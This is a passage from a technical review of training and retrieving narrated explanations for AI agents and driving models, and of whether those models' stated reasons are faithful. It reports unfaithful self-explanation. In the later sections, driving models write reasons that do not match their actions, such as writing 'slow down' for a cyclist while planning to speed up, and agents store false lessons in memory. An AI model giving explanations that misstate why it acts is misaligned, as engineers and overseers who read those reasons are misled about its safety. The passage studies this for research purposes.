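The last row of the table is the closest to ordinary narration, because the learner copies text that another model wrote. This method had the highest accuracy, but it lowered the learner's average on general visual tests from 54.8% to 51.0%, while reinforcement learning with the rubric raised it to 56.1%.

### Listing causes before seeing the response

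Human annotators can also commit to a reason before they see what happened. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA researchers built a dataset of 700,000 driving clips with written reasons. They had found that explanations in earlier datasets were often vague ("be cautious") or cited things that happened only after the car had reacted.

Their labels use a fixed list of 15 driving decisions. Seven concern speed, such as yielding or following the vehicle ahead, and eight concern steering, such as changing lanes. Each label contains at most one of each kind. Causes are open-ended but must be visible in the two seconds before a chosen moment. For sudden reactions, that moment is usually half a second before the car starts to change its behaviour.

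People labelled about a tenth of the data in two stages. In the first, the annotator watched only two seconds of driving and marked whatever might affect it, such as a pedestrian or a red light. In the second, the annotator watched the next six seconds, rejected the clip if the driving was unsafe or illegal, and picked the car's first decision. The written explanation could cite only causes marked in the first stage, route instructions and traffic rules.

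A second annotator checks every label, and experienced auditors review another 10–20%. If none of the marked causes explains the decision, the annotator has to label the cause as unobserved. If the car's behaviour doesn't change, the decision is "none".

The two stages stop annotators from adding a convenient cause after they know the outcome, but annotators can still choose the wrong cause from those they marked. On the city street, the pedestrian, the amber light and the van are all visible before the car brakes, so all three could be on the annotator's list. The checking rules then favour the most immediate cause. If a car stops behind another car at a red light, for example, the label should give the stopped car as the reason. This makes the labels consistent, but the explanation would be false if the driver began braking because of the light.

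GPT-5 labels the rest of the data instead of human annotators. It receives the full video and the car's later path, with an instruction to look for causes only in the first two seconds. The labelling tool builds in this separation between past and future for people, but for GPT-5 it depends on whether the model follows its prompt. This is a weakness, because the driving study's human raters found that a narrator's explanations got worse when it had seen the later path.

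The researchers also used GPT-5 to evaluate the labels, through true-or-false questions about the decision, the causes and the link between them. Its judgements agreed with people's 92% of the time. In this evaluation, the structured labels scored 132.8% higher on causal relationships than free-form explanations. However, GPT-5 may miss errors in its own labels, and the human graders had no direct access to the driver's reasons either.

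The training results are more modest. The researchers trained copies of a small model to predict the path alone, the path and a short description of the movement (such as "gentle decelerate"), or the path and the structured reasons. The table shows the average distance in metres between the real path and the best of six predictions over six seconds, so lower is better.

| Training | Ordinary scenes | Challenging scenes |
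|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.834 | 0.994 |
| Movements, then path | 0.821 | 0.928 |
| Reasons, then path | 0.794 | 0.868 |

In challenging scenes, the reasons reduced the error by 12.6 centimetres. Descriptions of the movements without reasons achieved 6.6 centimetres of that reduction. In simulated driving, the share of scenarios in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. Near misses fell from 4% to 3%, which is well within the margin of error. These comparisons show that the structured reasons were useful, but not that the restriction on causes made them useful, because none of the models trained on free-form explanations.

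### Keeping the answer in view

Hiding the result isn't practical for some narrations. For example, a developer may have a carefully edited answer to a question that a narrator would never reproduce without seeing the answer first. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* that telling the narrator not to reveal the answer until the end can backfire.

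They measured how strongly the visible answer steers the narrator's writing. The measure uses entropy, H, which is high when the model is unsure what word comes next:

steering = average over words of [H(next word | question, text so far) − H(next word | question, answer, text so far)]

If seeing the answer makes each next word much easier to predict, the answer is steering the text, even if the text never mentions it. Telling the narrator not to reveal the answer slightly reduced the number of words shared with the answer, but raised the steering score from 47.5 to 52.5. Text can therefore share fewer words with the answer and still depend on it more. As an analogy, Peng and colleagues point to people who try not to think of a white bear and so keep thinking of it.

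In their alternative, the narrator writes an outline first. It sees the question and the answer and lists abstract steps, each with one of eight labels, such as "plan", "infer" or "backtrack". A step may be "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". The narrator then writes the full reasoning from this outline, with the question and the answer still in view. This lowered the steering score to 33.3. In another version, they trained the narrator to write these outlines, because a narrator that is only prompted sometimes skips labels or includes results.

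The next table shows scores for Qwen3-8B after training on each kind of narration. Arena-Hard tests open-ended requests, MultiChallenge tests long conversations, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

| Narrations | Arena-Hard | MultiChallenge | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain explanation of the answer | 50.8 | 38.2 | 33.3 |
| "Do not reveal the answer until the end" | 51.5 | 35.5 | 35.0 |
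| A stronger warning not to reveal it | 52.8 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Outline first | 56.3 | 39.4 | 40.0 |
| Outline first, trained narrator | 59.5 | 41.2 | 44.2 |

Outlines helped on all three tests. But Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% on AIME before this training, so it lost much of its mathematical ability even when trained on the best narrations. Some of the loss probably comes from the training questions, which were general user requests and included little competition mathematics. This comparison has no learner trained on blind reasoning, so it can't show how much of the loss came from the questions and how much from the answer being visible.

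Peng and colleagues made such a comparison on Arena-Hard with 16,000 examples. A learner trained on blind reasoning scored 45.2, or 46.7 when the narrator made three attempts and kept the best. Learners scored 44.0 when trained on plain explanations of the answer and 48.2 when trained on outlines. With a different narrator and judge, outlines beat the best of three blind attempts by only 0.4 points. Reasoning written with the answer visible can therefore be at least as good for a learner as blind reasoning, if the narrator plans abstractly first. However, the supplied answers may have been better than those the blind narrator wrote, which would explain part of the advantage.

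The results of telling the narrator to hold back the answer seem to conflict with those of Lee and colleagues, who removed most of the harm in mathematics with a similar instruction. One likely reason is that a narrator can leave out a single number until the last line, but the content of a long reply to a user's request appears throughout any reasoning about it. Lee and colleagues also told the narrator to derive the answer from scratch, while the instruction here was mainly about what to hide.

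### Letting the narrator disagree

A narrator that has to justify every recorded action will also justify the mistakes. *GUI-Libra* (Yang et al.) tries to prevent this by letting the narrator choose a different action. The narrator writes its reasoning, the action type and a description of the target, such as "the search box", but the coordinates of a click always come from the original recording.

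If the narrator picks a different button from the one the actor clicked, its description won't match the recorded coordinates. To check for this, another model uses the description to draw a box around the target on the screenshot, and the step stays in the data only if the recorded click falls inside the box. Steps where the narrator picks a different button are therefore usually removed, and the learner doesn't train on the narrator's alternative. Removing them is still better than training on an argument for a wrong click. But the narrator sees the recorded action before it evaluates the options, and the surviving narrations give its own reasons for agreeing with that action rather than the actor's reasons for taking it.

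Yang and colleagues also found that detailed narrations can interfere with the actions they accompany. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on long narrations became much worse at locating items on a screen, while one trained on the same actions without narrations became only slightly worse. They therefore trained on each step both with and without its narration, and gave extra weight to the words and coordinates of the action. Their 4-billion-parameter agent completed 15.6 percentage points more tasks on AndroidWorld, a test of phone use, than the model they started from. That gain comes from the whole training process, including reinforcement learning.

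### Rewarding choices without copying explanations

An agent can learn from an expert without copying a narration. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to recognise the expert's action. At each step of a demonstration, the agent sees the situation and two possible actions in random order, one from the expert and one from the agent's own untrained policy. It reasons about them and picks one, and gets a reward of 1 if it picks the expert's action, whatever its reasoning. It then trains on the expert's actions in the usual way. In use, it acts without seeing any candidate actions.

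The most useful comparison is with self-reflection, in which the learner trains on monologues that defend the expert's action. Liu and colleagues gave both methods the same pairs of actions. These results for Qwen3-8B are success rates, except for ScienceWorld, which is scored out of 100.

| Test | Imitation only | Self-reflection | Choosing between actions, then imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar scenarios | 85.7 | 86.4 | 89.8 |
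| ALFWorld, unfamiliar scenarios | 79.9 | 79.1 | 83.6 |
| WebShop | 28.0 | 30.9 | 32.0 |
| ScienceWorld | 21.9 | 22.8 | 32.9 |

Learning to choose helped more than copying explanations of the choice. With a second model, Olmo-3-7B, self-reflection lowered success in familiar ALFWorld scenarios from 62.6% to 42.6%, while learning to choose raised it to 74.5%. Self-reflection had always beaten imitation in the original experiments by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, so its benefits seem to depend on the model or on how developers apply it. Liu and colleagues also ran controls with the same action pairs and with matched amounts of training, and concluded that neither the extra data nor the extra training explains their gains.

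The agent sees both actions before it reasons, which hurt performance in the driving experiment. The two results are compatible, because Liu and colleagues compared their method with training that involved no choice, and a version that showed the actions later might do even better. With two options, a guess earns the reward half the time, so training reinforces some bad reasoning. The method also assumes that the expert's action is the better one. If both would have worked, the reward trains the agent to prefer one for no reason.

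*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) uses written explanations as hints that appear only after the learner fails. The learner tries a problem several times without help. If every attempt fails, the program reveals the first part of a reference solution in the next round of training. It reveals more after each further failure and removes a part after a success. The program keeps a hinted attempt only if it earns a higher reward than all the unhinted attempts at the same problem. The learner then trains on its own successful text, with the hint removed from the input.

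Hints save a lot of searching. Suppose the learner solves a problem 1% of the time alone and 30% of the time with a hint. Eight unaided attempts have a 7.7% chance of at least one success. Four unaided and four hinted attempts have a chance of

1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.7⁴ = 77%

Phan and colleagues tested the parts of this method in a simulation with easy and hard problems. They put systematic errors in the reference solutions, which were wrong about three of the eight kinds of difficult decision. All learners then solved new hard problems without hints:

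| Training | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without hints | 0.0% |
| Copying the reference solutions | 12.8% |
| Full solution always visible | about 1% (chance) |
| Hints after failure, keeping only improved attempts | 99.5% |

Keeping every hinted attempt, including the wrong ones, worked about as poorly as copying the reference. The successful version needed only about seven accepted attempts per run, because the same difficult decisions came up in many problems.

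The method also worked on real mathematics problems, though the difference was much smaller. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 26.8% on four tests with the method and 19.7% with ordinary reinforcement learning. In another experiment, the full solution stayed visible throughout training. The learner soon earned high rewards with very short answers, but did worse when it had to work without the solution.

The learner in this method copies text that it wrote while looking at part of the reference, though it never copies the reference itself. This resembles the hints in STaR, which made Qwen3-8B worse when Lee and colleagues imitated them. Two differences may explain the better result here. First, the hint starts at the beginning of the solution and usually stops before the answer, so the learner still has to finish the solution. Second, the main part of the training uses attempts without hints, which would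 earn no reward if the learner had come to depend on them.

Rewarding the explanation directly is riskier. Alpamayo-R1 rewarded a driving model for reasoning that resembled the labels, as graded by another model. The grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of cases in which the car did what its reasoning described fell from 62% to 53%, and its predicted paths became slightly less accurate. A second reward, for agreement between reasoning and movement, raised that share to 85% and made the paths more accurate than before. The second reward depends only on whether a model that writes "slow down for the pedestrian" does slow down, so it would be just as high if the model had slowed down for a van instead.

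### What each procedure leaves unchecked

None of these procedures tests a reason by changing the situation and rerunning the actor, so all of them can produce a good reason that the actor didn't have.

| Procedure | What it guards against | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Sample thought and action blind, keep matches | Thoughts bent towards a known action | Other reasons for the same action; steps the model rarely gets right |
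| Decide first, then see candidate paths | Reasoning that starts from the options instead of the scene | Other reasons for the same path; mistakes in the rubric |
| People list causes before seeing the car's response | Causes from the future, or added to fit the outcome | Which of the listed causes the driver responded to |
| GPT-5 labels causes with the later video in view | Vague decisions | Whether the later video influenced its choice of causes |
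| Write an abstract outline before the reasoning | Details of the answer steering each sentence | The answer's influence on the outline |
| Let the narrator choose another action | Arguments for mistaken actions | The influence of seeing the recorded action first |
| Reward the choice of the expert's action | Copying made-up explanations | The reasoning behind a correct choice; alternatives that were equally good |
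| Give hints only after failure, keep improved attempts | Copying errors in the reference; dependence on hints | Faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer |

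## What happens when narrations are retrieved instead of trained on?

Developers can store narrated episodes instead of training the learner on them. When a new situation resembles a stored one, a program copies the old episode, including its stated reason, into the learner's prompt.

### From a stored episode to a new decision

In *RAG-Driver*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a driving model that works this way. Its store contains recordings of human drivers with explanations that Kim and colleagues collected from paid onlookers rather than a language model.

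1. For each recording, the program stores the video, the car's speed and other movements, a sentence about what the driver did and a sentence about why.
2. A small network turns the video and the movements into a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers.
3. When the car meets a new scene, the network produces a vector v for it. The program compares v with each stored vector u by cosine similarity, (u · v) / (|u| |v|), which is 1 when the two point in the same direction.
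4. The program puts the two most similar episodes into the prompt, ahead of the new scene.
5. The learner writes what the car is doing and why, then predicts its next speed and direction.

In the paper's sample prompt, the explanation for a stop in the retrieved episode is that traffic has stopped in front. The expected answer for the new scene gives the same reason, word for word.

Retrieval adds the retrieved text m to the policy's input, so the learner acts according to π(a | x, m). This does not change the policy π, whereas training on narrations does.

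### A wrong reason in the store

Suppose a person has to delete some rows from a spreadsheet. The file is read-only, so they save a copy under a new name and edit the copy. The narrator overlooks the read-only label and writes that the person wanted a backup before deleting anything.

Later, an agent has to delete rows from a budget that a whole team uses. The program retrieves the episode because the stored reason, though false, fits this task. The agent saves a copy and edits that, which was right for the read-only file but here wrongly leaves the team's budget unchanged. The program may also fail to retrieve the episode when it would help. If the agent has to fix a typo in another read-only file, the program may not find the episode, because its text mentions backups and deleted rows but not read-only files.

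In training, this narration would be one of thousands and would probably have little effect on the learner, but that effect would be hard to find in the parameters and remove. In a store, a developer can read the sentence and correct or delete it, and the change takes effect in the next prompt. Until then, the sentence can affect every task that involves deleting rows. If the program retrieves only one or two episodes at a time, the prompt may contain nothing to contradict it.

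Deleting an episode doesn't always remove its influence. Yuan and colleagues trained the network that produces the vectors on the explanations themselves. They gave it a scene s, a scene p with a similar explanation and a scene n with a different one, and minimised

max(|s − p| − |s − n| + margin, 0)

where each letter stands for the scene's vector. This moves scenes with similarly worded explanations closer together. If an onlooker wrote that a driver stopped for a pedestrian when the real reason was a traffic light, the network learns to match that scene with stops for pedestrians. Deleting the episode afterwards wouldn't undo this.

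### Borrowed explanations of driving

Yuan and colleagues compared their model with two others, one without retrieval and one that retrieved the most similar-looking videos. Higher text scores and lower errors are better. The text scores measure how closely the learner's sentences resemble the human ones.

| Retrieval | Stated action | Stated reason | Speed error (m/s) | Direction error (degrees) |
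|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 222.1 | 58.9 | 0.67 | 5.61 |
| Similar-looking videos | 222.1 | 83.1 | 0.78 | 5.61 |
| Videos and movements, matched as above | 260.9 | 109.1 | 0.69 | 4.48 |

Retrieval nearly doubled the score for reasons. It also improved predictions of direction, but not of speed. Some of the improvement in the text may come from copying the onlookers' phrasing, since the stored and test explanations come from the same dataset. A test in London used explanations from a driving instructor and had only 58 questions. The score for reasons there rose from 4.7 to 17.1, although all the stored episodes were from the United States.

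No version of the model retrieved the actions without the reasons, so the experiment can't show what the reasons contributed. The learner also needed training to use retrieved episodes. Without that training, it produced random strings when given them.

Agents that operate computers can use human demonstrations too. *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) retrieves tutorial videos from YouTube, infers the actions from changes on the screen and has Gemini 2.5 Flash write a reason for each action. Adding these examples to the prompt raised success on OSWorld by up to 3 percentage points. Training on the videos raised it by up to 11 points, but with different models and without the written reasons.

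*UI-Mate* (2026) uses demonstrations from a person doing a related task or a stronger agent doing the same one. A model annotates the intent behind each action, but the agent's prompt contains only a summary of goals and subtasks, without the clicks. Leaving out the clicks lets the agent adapt when the screen looks different, but it also removes the evidence that might have shown a stated intent was wrong.

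### Correcting the demonstration as well as explaining it

*VLM Agents Generate Their Own Memories* (Sarch, Jang and colleagues, 2024) started from flawed demonstrations. Its method, ICAL, turned 250 videos of people doing simulated household tasks into examples for a language model. The videos had no action labels, so a separate network inferred the actions and sometimes got them wrong. The people also made mistakes. One picked up a knife, looked up and down, and put it back for no apparent reason.

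GPT-4V first corrects the actions and adds comments about causes, subgoals and changes to objects. One comment is that a box is already open, so there is no need to close it after putting the watches inside. An agent then tries the corrected plan while a person watches. If an action fails, the person explains the problem in ordinary language, for example that the toaster holds only one slice, and GPT-4V revises both the plan and the comments. The program stores the example only if the task succeeds within a fixed number of corrections, as happened for 122 of the 250.

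For a new task, the program retrieves the five stored examples with the most similar instructions and scenes. The table shows results for GPT-3.5 in unfamiliar houses.

| Examples in the prompt | Tasks completed | Goal conditions met |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 24.6% |
| Raw demonstrations, inferred actions | 17.2% | 26.6% |
| Raw demonstrations, true actions | 26.5% | 29.5% |
| Examples written by experts | 34.5% | 36.7% |
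| ICAL without GPT-4V's first corrections and comments | 29.4% | 44.9% |
| ICAL without human feedback | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| ICAL | 35.1% | 49.3% |

The agent completed twice as many tasks with ICAL as with raw demonstrations and inferred actions, but the reasons in ICAL's comments don't account for all of the gain. Replacing the inferred actions with the true ones, without any comments, added 9.3 points. GPT-4V's first pass added 5.7 points, but it both corrected the actions and wrote the comments, and Sarch and colleagues didn't test the two separately.

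GPT-3.5 completed 23.2% of tasks when fine-tuned on the ICAL examples without retrieval, 35.1% with retrieval alone, and 35.8% with both. With about a hundred examples, the model gained much more from having the relevant ones in its prompt than from training on them. This may not hold for the much larger datasets that developers use to train computer-use agents.

The human check catches mistakes that make the task fail. A false comment that doesn't affect the plan can pass the check and appear in later prompts, including those in which GPT-4V annotates new demonstrations. The comments also aren't meant to recover why the person acted as they did. If GPT-4V removes the episode with the knife, the stored reasons explain a better plan than the one the person followed.

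Sarch and colleagues also used ICAL to predict what people in everyday videos would do next, which depends more on the person's own intentions. For this task they had no human feedback and no way to try out a plan. The error in predicting which objects people would use was 0.758 with ordinary worked examples and 0.693 with ICAL examples. The error in predicting what people would do with the objects hardly changed, from 0.788 to 0.780.

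### Agents that explain their own past

In most recent work on stored reasons, agents narrate their own behaviour rather than another agent's. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the agent starts with an empty store of lessons. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded, and the agent's model extracts several lessons from the attempt. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a longer explanation. For the next task, the program retrieves relevant lessons and adds them to the agent's instructions.

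On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 40.5% of tasks without memory, 42.1% with raw records of past attempts and 48.8% with ReasoningBank. On the shopping tasks, lessons from failures raised the success rate from 46.5% to 49.7%.

The judge was right about success or failure on only 72.7% of those shopping tasks, so in more than a quarter of cases the model was explaining a failure as a success, or the reverse. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with different levels of accuracy and found that the agent's success rate was similar for judges that were right between 70% and 90% of the time. They take this as a sign that the method is robust. It also suggests that the success rate is a poor way to detect false lessons, since it changed little even when there were many more of them.

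*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared raw records with stored lessons and found the opposite. It tested three models on three benchmarks, with agents updating their memories over ten rounds. Average success was 53.5% with raw records, 49.0% with stored lessons and 49.3% with both. The best method reached 59.9%. It stored only the raw records, wrote new guidance for a task when that seemed useful and discarded the guidance afterwards.

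The two teams used different benchmarks and extracted lessons differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other. The ten rounds may also have given bad lessons more time to do harm. Wang and colleagues compared storing the guidance for later tasks with discarding it after use. Discarding it was better in all four comparisons, by 3.3 to 28 points.

They also tested whether the correctness of a stored rule matters. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of rules for using everyday apps, one correct and one incorrect, on the same subject. An agent completed 23% of 30 tasks without rules, 40% with the correct rules and 20% with the incorrect ones. The truth of the text clearly made a difference here, mostly because the correct rules helped. With the incorrect rules, the agent completed only about one task fewer than it did without rules. However, these rules described how apps work, not why anyone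 acted as they did.

### How an error spreads through the store

An agent that retrieves a similar past case tends to repeat what it did in that case. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found this in agents that query health records, plan a car's path and identify network attacks. The more closely a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the retrieved output. They then varied which attempts the agents could add to their memory. The table shows the success rates.

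| What the agent adds to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that an automatic check approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that agree with the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The driving agent began with 180 examples of real driving, and it performed worse when it added all of its own attempts than when it kept only those examples. To isolate the effect of copied errors, Xiong and colleagues let it retrieve the same cases but replaced its own planned paths with the correct ones. From the start, the agent performed better with the correct paths. The gap grew over time when the agent stored every attempt or relied on the automatic check.

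Selective deletion can raise or lower an agent's success. One rule removes a record once the agent has retrieved it several times with poor results on average. With accurate checking, this raised success on health records from 38.9% to 42.7%. With the automatic check, it lowered success on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because the check sometimes led the agent to delete useful records. Because the rule removes records based on their results, a false reason that usually retrieves a suitable action would stay.

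Most of these records contain outputs such as code or planned paths. Agents could plausibly copy stated reasons in the same way, but this experiment doesn't test that.

An error can also return after someone deletes the narration that introduced it. In the spreadsheet example, the agent has already saved unnecessary copies in several tasks, and the records of those tasks are in the store. A model that summarises them may conclude that agents should always save a copy before deleting rows. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction.

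Their evidence for it is only correlational. They flagged a lesson as harmful if agents did worse on tasks where they retrieved it. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons drawn from attempts that used a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But agents may retrieve certain lessons mainly for difficult tasks, which would make both the old and new lessons look harmful.

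### Does anyone check whether the stored reasons are true?

*Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey of agents with lasting memory, describes systems that store lessons with "no separate gate that asks whether the induced lesson is actually true". Some newer methods require evidence, such as *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), whose prompts require the model to link its lessons to a decision the agent made and to what happened next. This makes it easier to check claims about what the decision led to, but not claims about why the agent made it.

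Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, checked stored explanations separately from task success, but the agents they studied were explaining their own failures. They studied Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes a note about why it failed and rereads it before trying again. In old logs of GPT-3.5 doing simulated household chores, they found 16 tasks where the agent kept writing nearly the same note. None of the 121 notes for these tasks named the object the agent was supposed to use. In one task, the agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 notes were about a tomato and a microwave.

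When Dixit and colleagues erased the notes before each attempt, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks on its first try. With the notes, those tasks had taken seven and eight attempts. The researchers then had a program list the actions that had failed and gave this list to the model before it wrote each note. The share of notes that named the right object rose to 86%, but the agent solved only three of the 16 tasks. A newer model, GPT-4o-mini, named the right object in every note and solved two tasks. Notes can therefore become much more accurate without the agent solving many more tasks, so researchers need to measure accuracy and success separately. Naming the right object is a weak test of accuracy, though, because the note can still blame the wrong action.

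*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) uses "faithful" in a different sense, to mean that an agent's behaviour depends on its stored lessons. It tests this by blanking out, corrupting or replacing the lessons. An agent could pass by relying heavily on a false lesson.

A limited search of papers from June 2025 onwards found no study that tests whether stored reasons for another actor's behaviour are true, separately from whether they help with the task. The search-and-rescue agents would suit such a test because their real strategies are known. The test would also need less compute than comparing true and false reasons in training, because researchers can change the stored text and rerun the learner without retraining it.

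## Does a learner trained on narrations explain itself truthfully?

After training on narrations, a learner chooses its own actions and generates its own explanations for them. "I'm slowing down because a pedestrian is at the kerb" may have started as a narrator's guess about a human driver, but when a driving model generates the same sentence, it is a claim about why the model itself is slowing down.

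People read such explanations to check whether a system is safe. Suppose a car slows down at crossings only because the vehicles ahead of it do, but each time writes that it is slowing for pedestrians. An engineer who reads these explanations will conclude that the car responds to pedestrians, and may not find out otherwise until it fails to slow for them at a crossing with no other traffic.

A learner trained on narrations can still explain itself untruthfully. If the camera images are enough to predict that the driver braked, the learner can do well on the action term of the objective, −log π(a | x, c), while ignoring the narration c. The other term only rewards it for imitating the narrator, and learners do pick up a narrator's habits this way, such as stating the answer early. Neither term measures whether the written reason matches what makes the learner act.

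A driving model's written reason can be true of the model in two ways. It may influence the action, so that editing the text changes what the car does. Or it may correctly report what in the scene influences the action, even if the model would have acted the same way without writing anything. Researchers can test for the first by changing the text and for the second by changing the scene. A model that writes that it must brake for a pedestrian who isn't there, and then brakes because of what it wrote, would pass the first test and fail the second.

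### Better driving without better reasons

Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of Alpamayo, the NVIDIA driving model that learned from labels with a fixed list of decisions. One version was trained only to copy annotated demonstrations, and the other was also trained with reinforcement learning. For each of 200 samples, an annotator looked at the camera image and the reasons both versions gave, and judged whether the reasons differed and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's planned path was closer to the real one.

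If the reasons guided the driving, better paths should come with better reasons. This was partly true for steering, where reinforcement learning improved the path most reliably when it also improved the reasons. But the path often got closer to the real one even when the reasons stayed the same, when neither the original nor the retrained model's reasons fitted the scene, or when the annotator preferred the original model's reasons. Foutter and colleagues call the link weak and inconclusive. It is also only a correlation, so it can't establish whether either model used its reasons.

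### Overwriting the reasons

To establish mechanistic faithfulness, researchers have to overwrite part of the text and let the model continue. The models that Foutter and colleagues trained write a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, such as keeping to the lane, before they plan a path. If someone replaces the decision with "turn right", a mechanistically faithful model must satisfy

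π(a | do(decision = "turn right"), x) = π(a | decision = "turn right")

The right-hand side doesn't contain the scene x, so the camera images can affect the path only through the text. This standard is very strict, because "turn right" doesn't describe where the road bends, and a car that planned its path from those two words alone would soon leave the road. It is more practical to require that the new decision change the path a lot.

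Alpamayo failed even that when *CausalDriveBench* inserted contradictory reasons. In the scene tested, the car accelerates straight through a green light. Alpamayo-1.5 planned essentially the same path whether the text called for braking at a red light or turning left. It did so even when *CausalDriveBench* blocked its access to the camera images and the car's recent movements, which left the text as the main source of information. Removing the reasons also made no visible difference as long as the images and movement data remained.

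OpenREAD, another driving model, responded to the inserted reasons only when it had no images of the road. Two general-purpose models also didn't respond to the reasons when they had the images, and they produced unusable paths without the images.

This probe covers only one scene, and the researchers judged the paths by their shape. The inserted text also contradicted the images. If the camera shows a green light and the text describes a red one, a car that follows the camera is arguably driving correctly. The result still counts against treating Alpamayo's reasons as the cause of its driving, but it leaves open whether they correctly report what the model responds to in the images.

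Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran a broader test on four driving models and two benchmarks. Changing any words might move the path a little, so they compared each change of meaning with a paraphrase:

effect of meaning = (change in path after altering the meaning) − (change in path after a paraphrase)

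For example, one edit turns "nudge left" for a truck on the right into "nudge right" for a truck on the left. In every kind of model tested, such edits had small effects compared with blanking the cameras. Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so an effect that is small by comparison could still matter on the road.

Manalu and colleagues also edited the scenes shown to three of the models. They chose objects that a model had given as a reason for its action, such as a stopped vehicle, and erased them from every camera view, along with their shadows and reflections. They prepared 425 such cases. The model then wrote new reasons and planned a new path, so the researchers could see whether both changed or only one. This is the same test as removing the pedestrian, but applied to the learner instead of the human driver. From both kinds of test, they conclude that the reasons are only weakly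 coupled to the driving.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found a similar gap by retraining models with parts of their input missing. Removing information about the car's movements and route made planning much worse, while removing the reasoning made little difference. This suggests the models didn't need reasoning to plan well, but the experiment doesn't test whether a given model uses the reasons it writes.

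Some models do act on their written reasoning. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports that written reasoning had a strong causal influence on decisions when the model had to produce it before acting. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a simulated robot was given the wrong instruction, supplying the correct reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate. Text probably matters more when it contains something the images don't, such as which of several possible tasks the robot should do. In driving, the images and the car's recent speed already predict most of what happens next.

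A model can also benefit from learning to write reasons even if it doesn't rely on them later. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) concludes that reasoning helps a robot when it shapes the model's internal representations, and that the written output matters less. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that robots trained on reasoning acted better even when they no longer wrote it.

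### Checking that the reasons fit together

Overwriting text during training is difficult, so Foutter and colleagues trained their models on a weaker condition, which they call trace consistency. A checker compares five pairs:

- the image and the description of the scene;
- the description and the justification;
- the justification and the decision;
- the decision and the planned path;
- the justification and the planned path.

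An output is consistent only if all five pairs match. The paper proves that a mechanistically faithful model would always pass, given a perfect checker, so a failed check is evidence against the stated reasons. But a pass doesn't show that the reasons are faithful. The car that slows for the vehicles ahead could describe a real pedestrian, write that it should yield, choose to yield and slow down. All five pairs would match, although the pedestrian had no effect on its speed.

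The narrator that wrote the training examples, Google's Gemini, was shown the car's action. It received the camera image with the car's future path drawn in red, an overhead view of that path and a chart of the car's speed. Its instructions were to justify the action based on the scene without mentioning the path or the chart. The learner was then trained to write these justifications before planning its own path.

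Foutter and colleagues built the checker, Pinocchio, by having Gemini judge the five pairs in 40,000 examples and training a smaller model on its judgements. Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of the judgements in a sample. Pinocchio's accuracy was 87%, counting consistent and inconsistent pairs equally. The researchers then used Pinocchio's scores as part of the reward in reinforcement learning. The table shows results for about 20,000 scenes in Germany, after training in the United States.

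| Reward | Average path error (m) | Fully consistent outputs |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Accurate path | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Reasoning that agrees with the expert's, graded by another model | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Accurate path and consistency, scored by Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Compared with training for accurate paths alone, Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 points and path error by about 4%. Most of its advantage over the third method was in matching the path to the text. Its descriptions matched the image less well, scoring 69.2% compared with 76.9% for the third method.

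Gemini wrote the original justifications, labelled Pinocchio's training data and judged the final results, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's preferences. The experiment also included a reward that tests the reasoning by swapping in alternatives, which is closer to the mechanistic definition. With this reward, consistency was almost unchanged, at 43.9%. Consistency only measures whether the text and path match, so we can't tell from it whether the path had come to depend more on the text.

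### Adding a cyclist to the road

The researchers also had Gemini edit 66 of the German scenes to add a hazard, such as a fire, an oncoming vehicle in the car's lane or a falling cyclist. A faithful model should change both its reasons and its path in response.

| Model | Reasons respond | Path responds | Both respond and match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
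| Trained for accurate paths | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The paper's reported 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo is a difference between five scenes and three. Even the five are hard to interpret. The Pinocchio-trained model's reasons responded in 12 of the 66 scenes and its path in 21, so if the two were unrelated, both would still respond in about four scenes (12 × 21 / 66).

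After the researchers added a cyclist, the model trained for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down, but planned to speed up. Alpamayo wrote that it would yield, but steered without slowing. A passenger who read either explanation would have expected the car to brake. Neither model had trained on AI-generated images, which may partly explain the poor scores.

### When a robot doesn't carry out its plan

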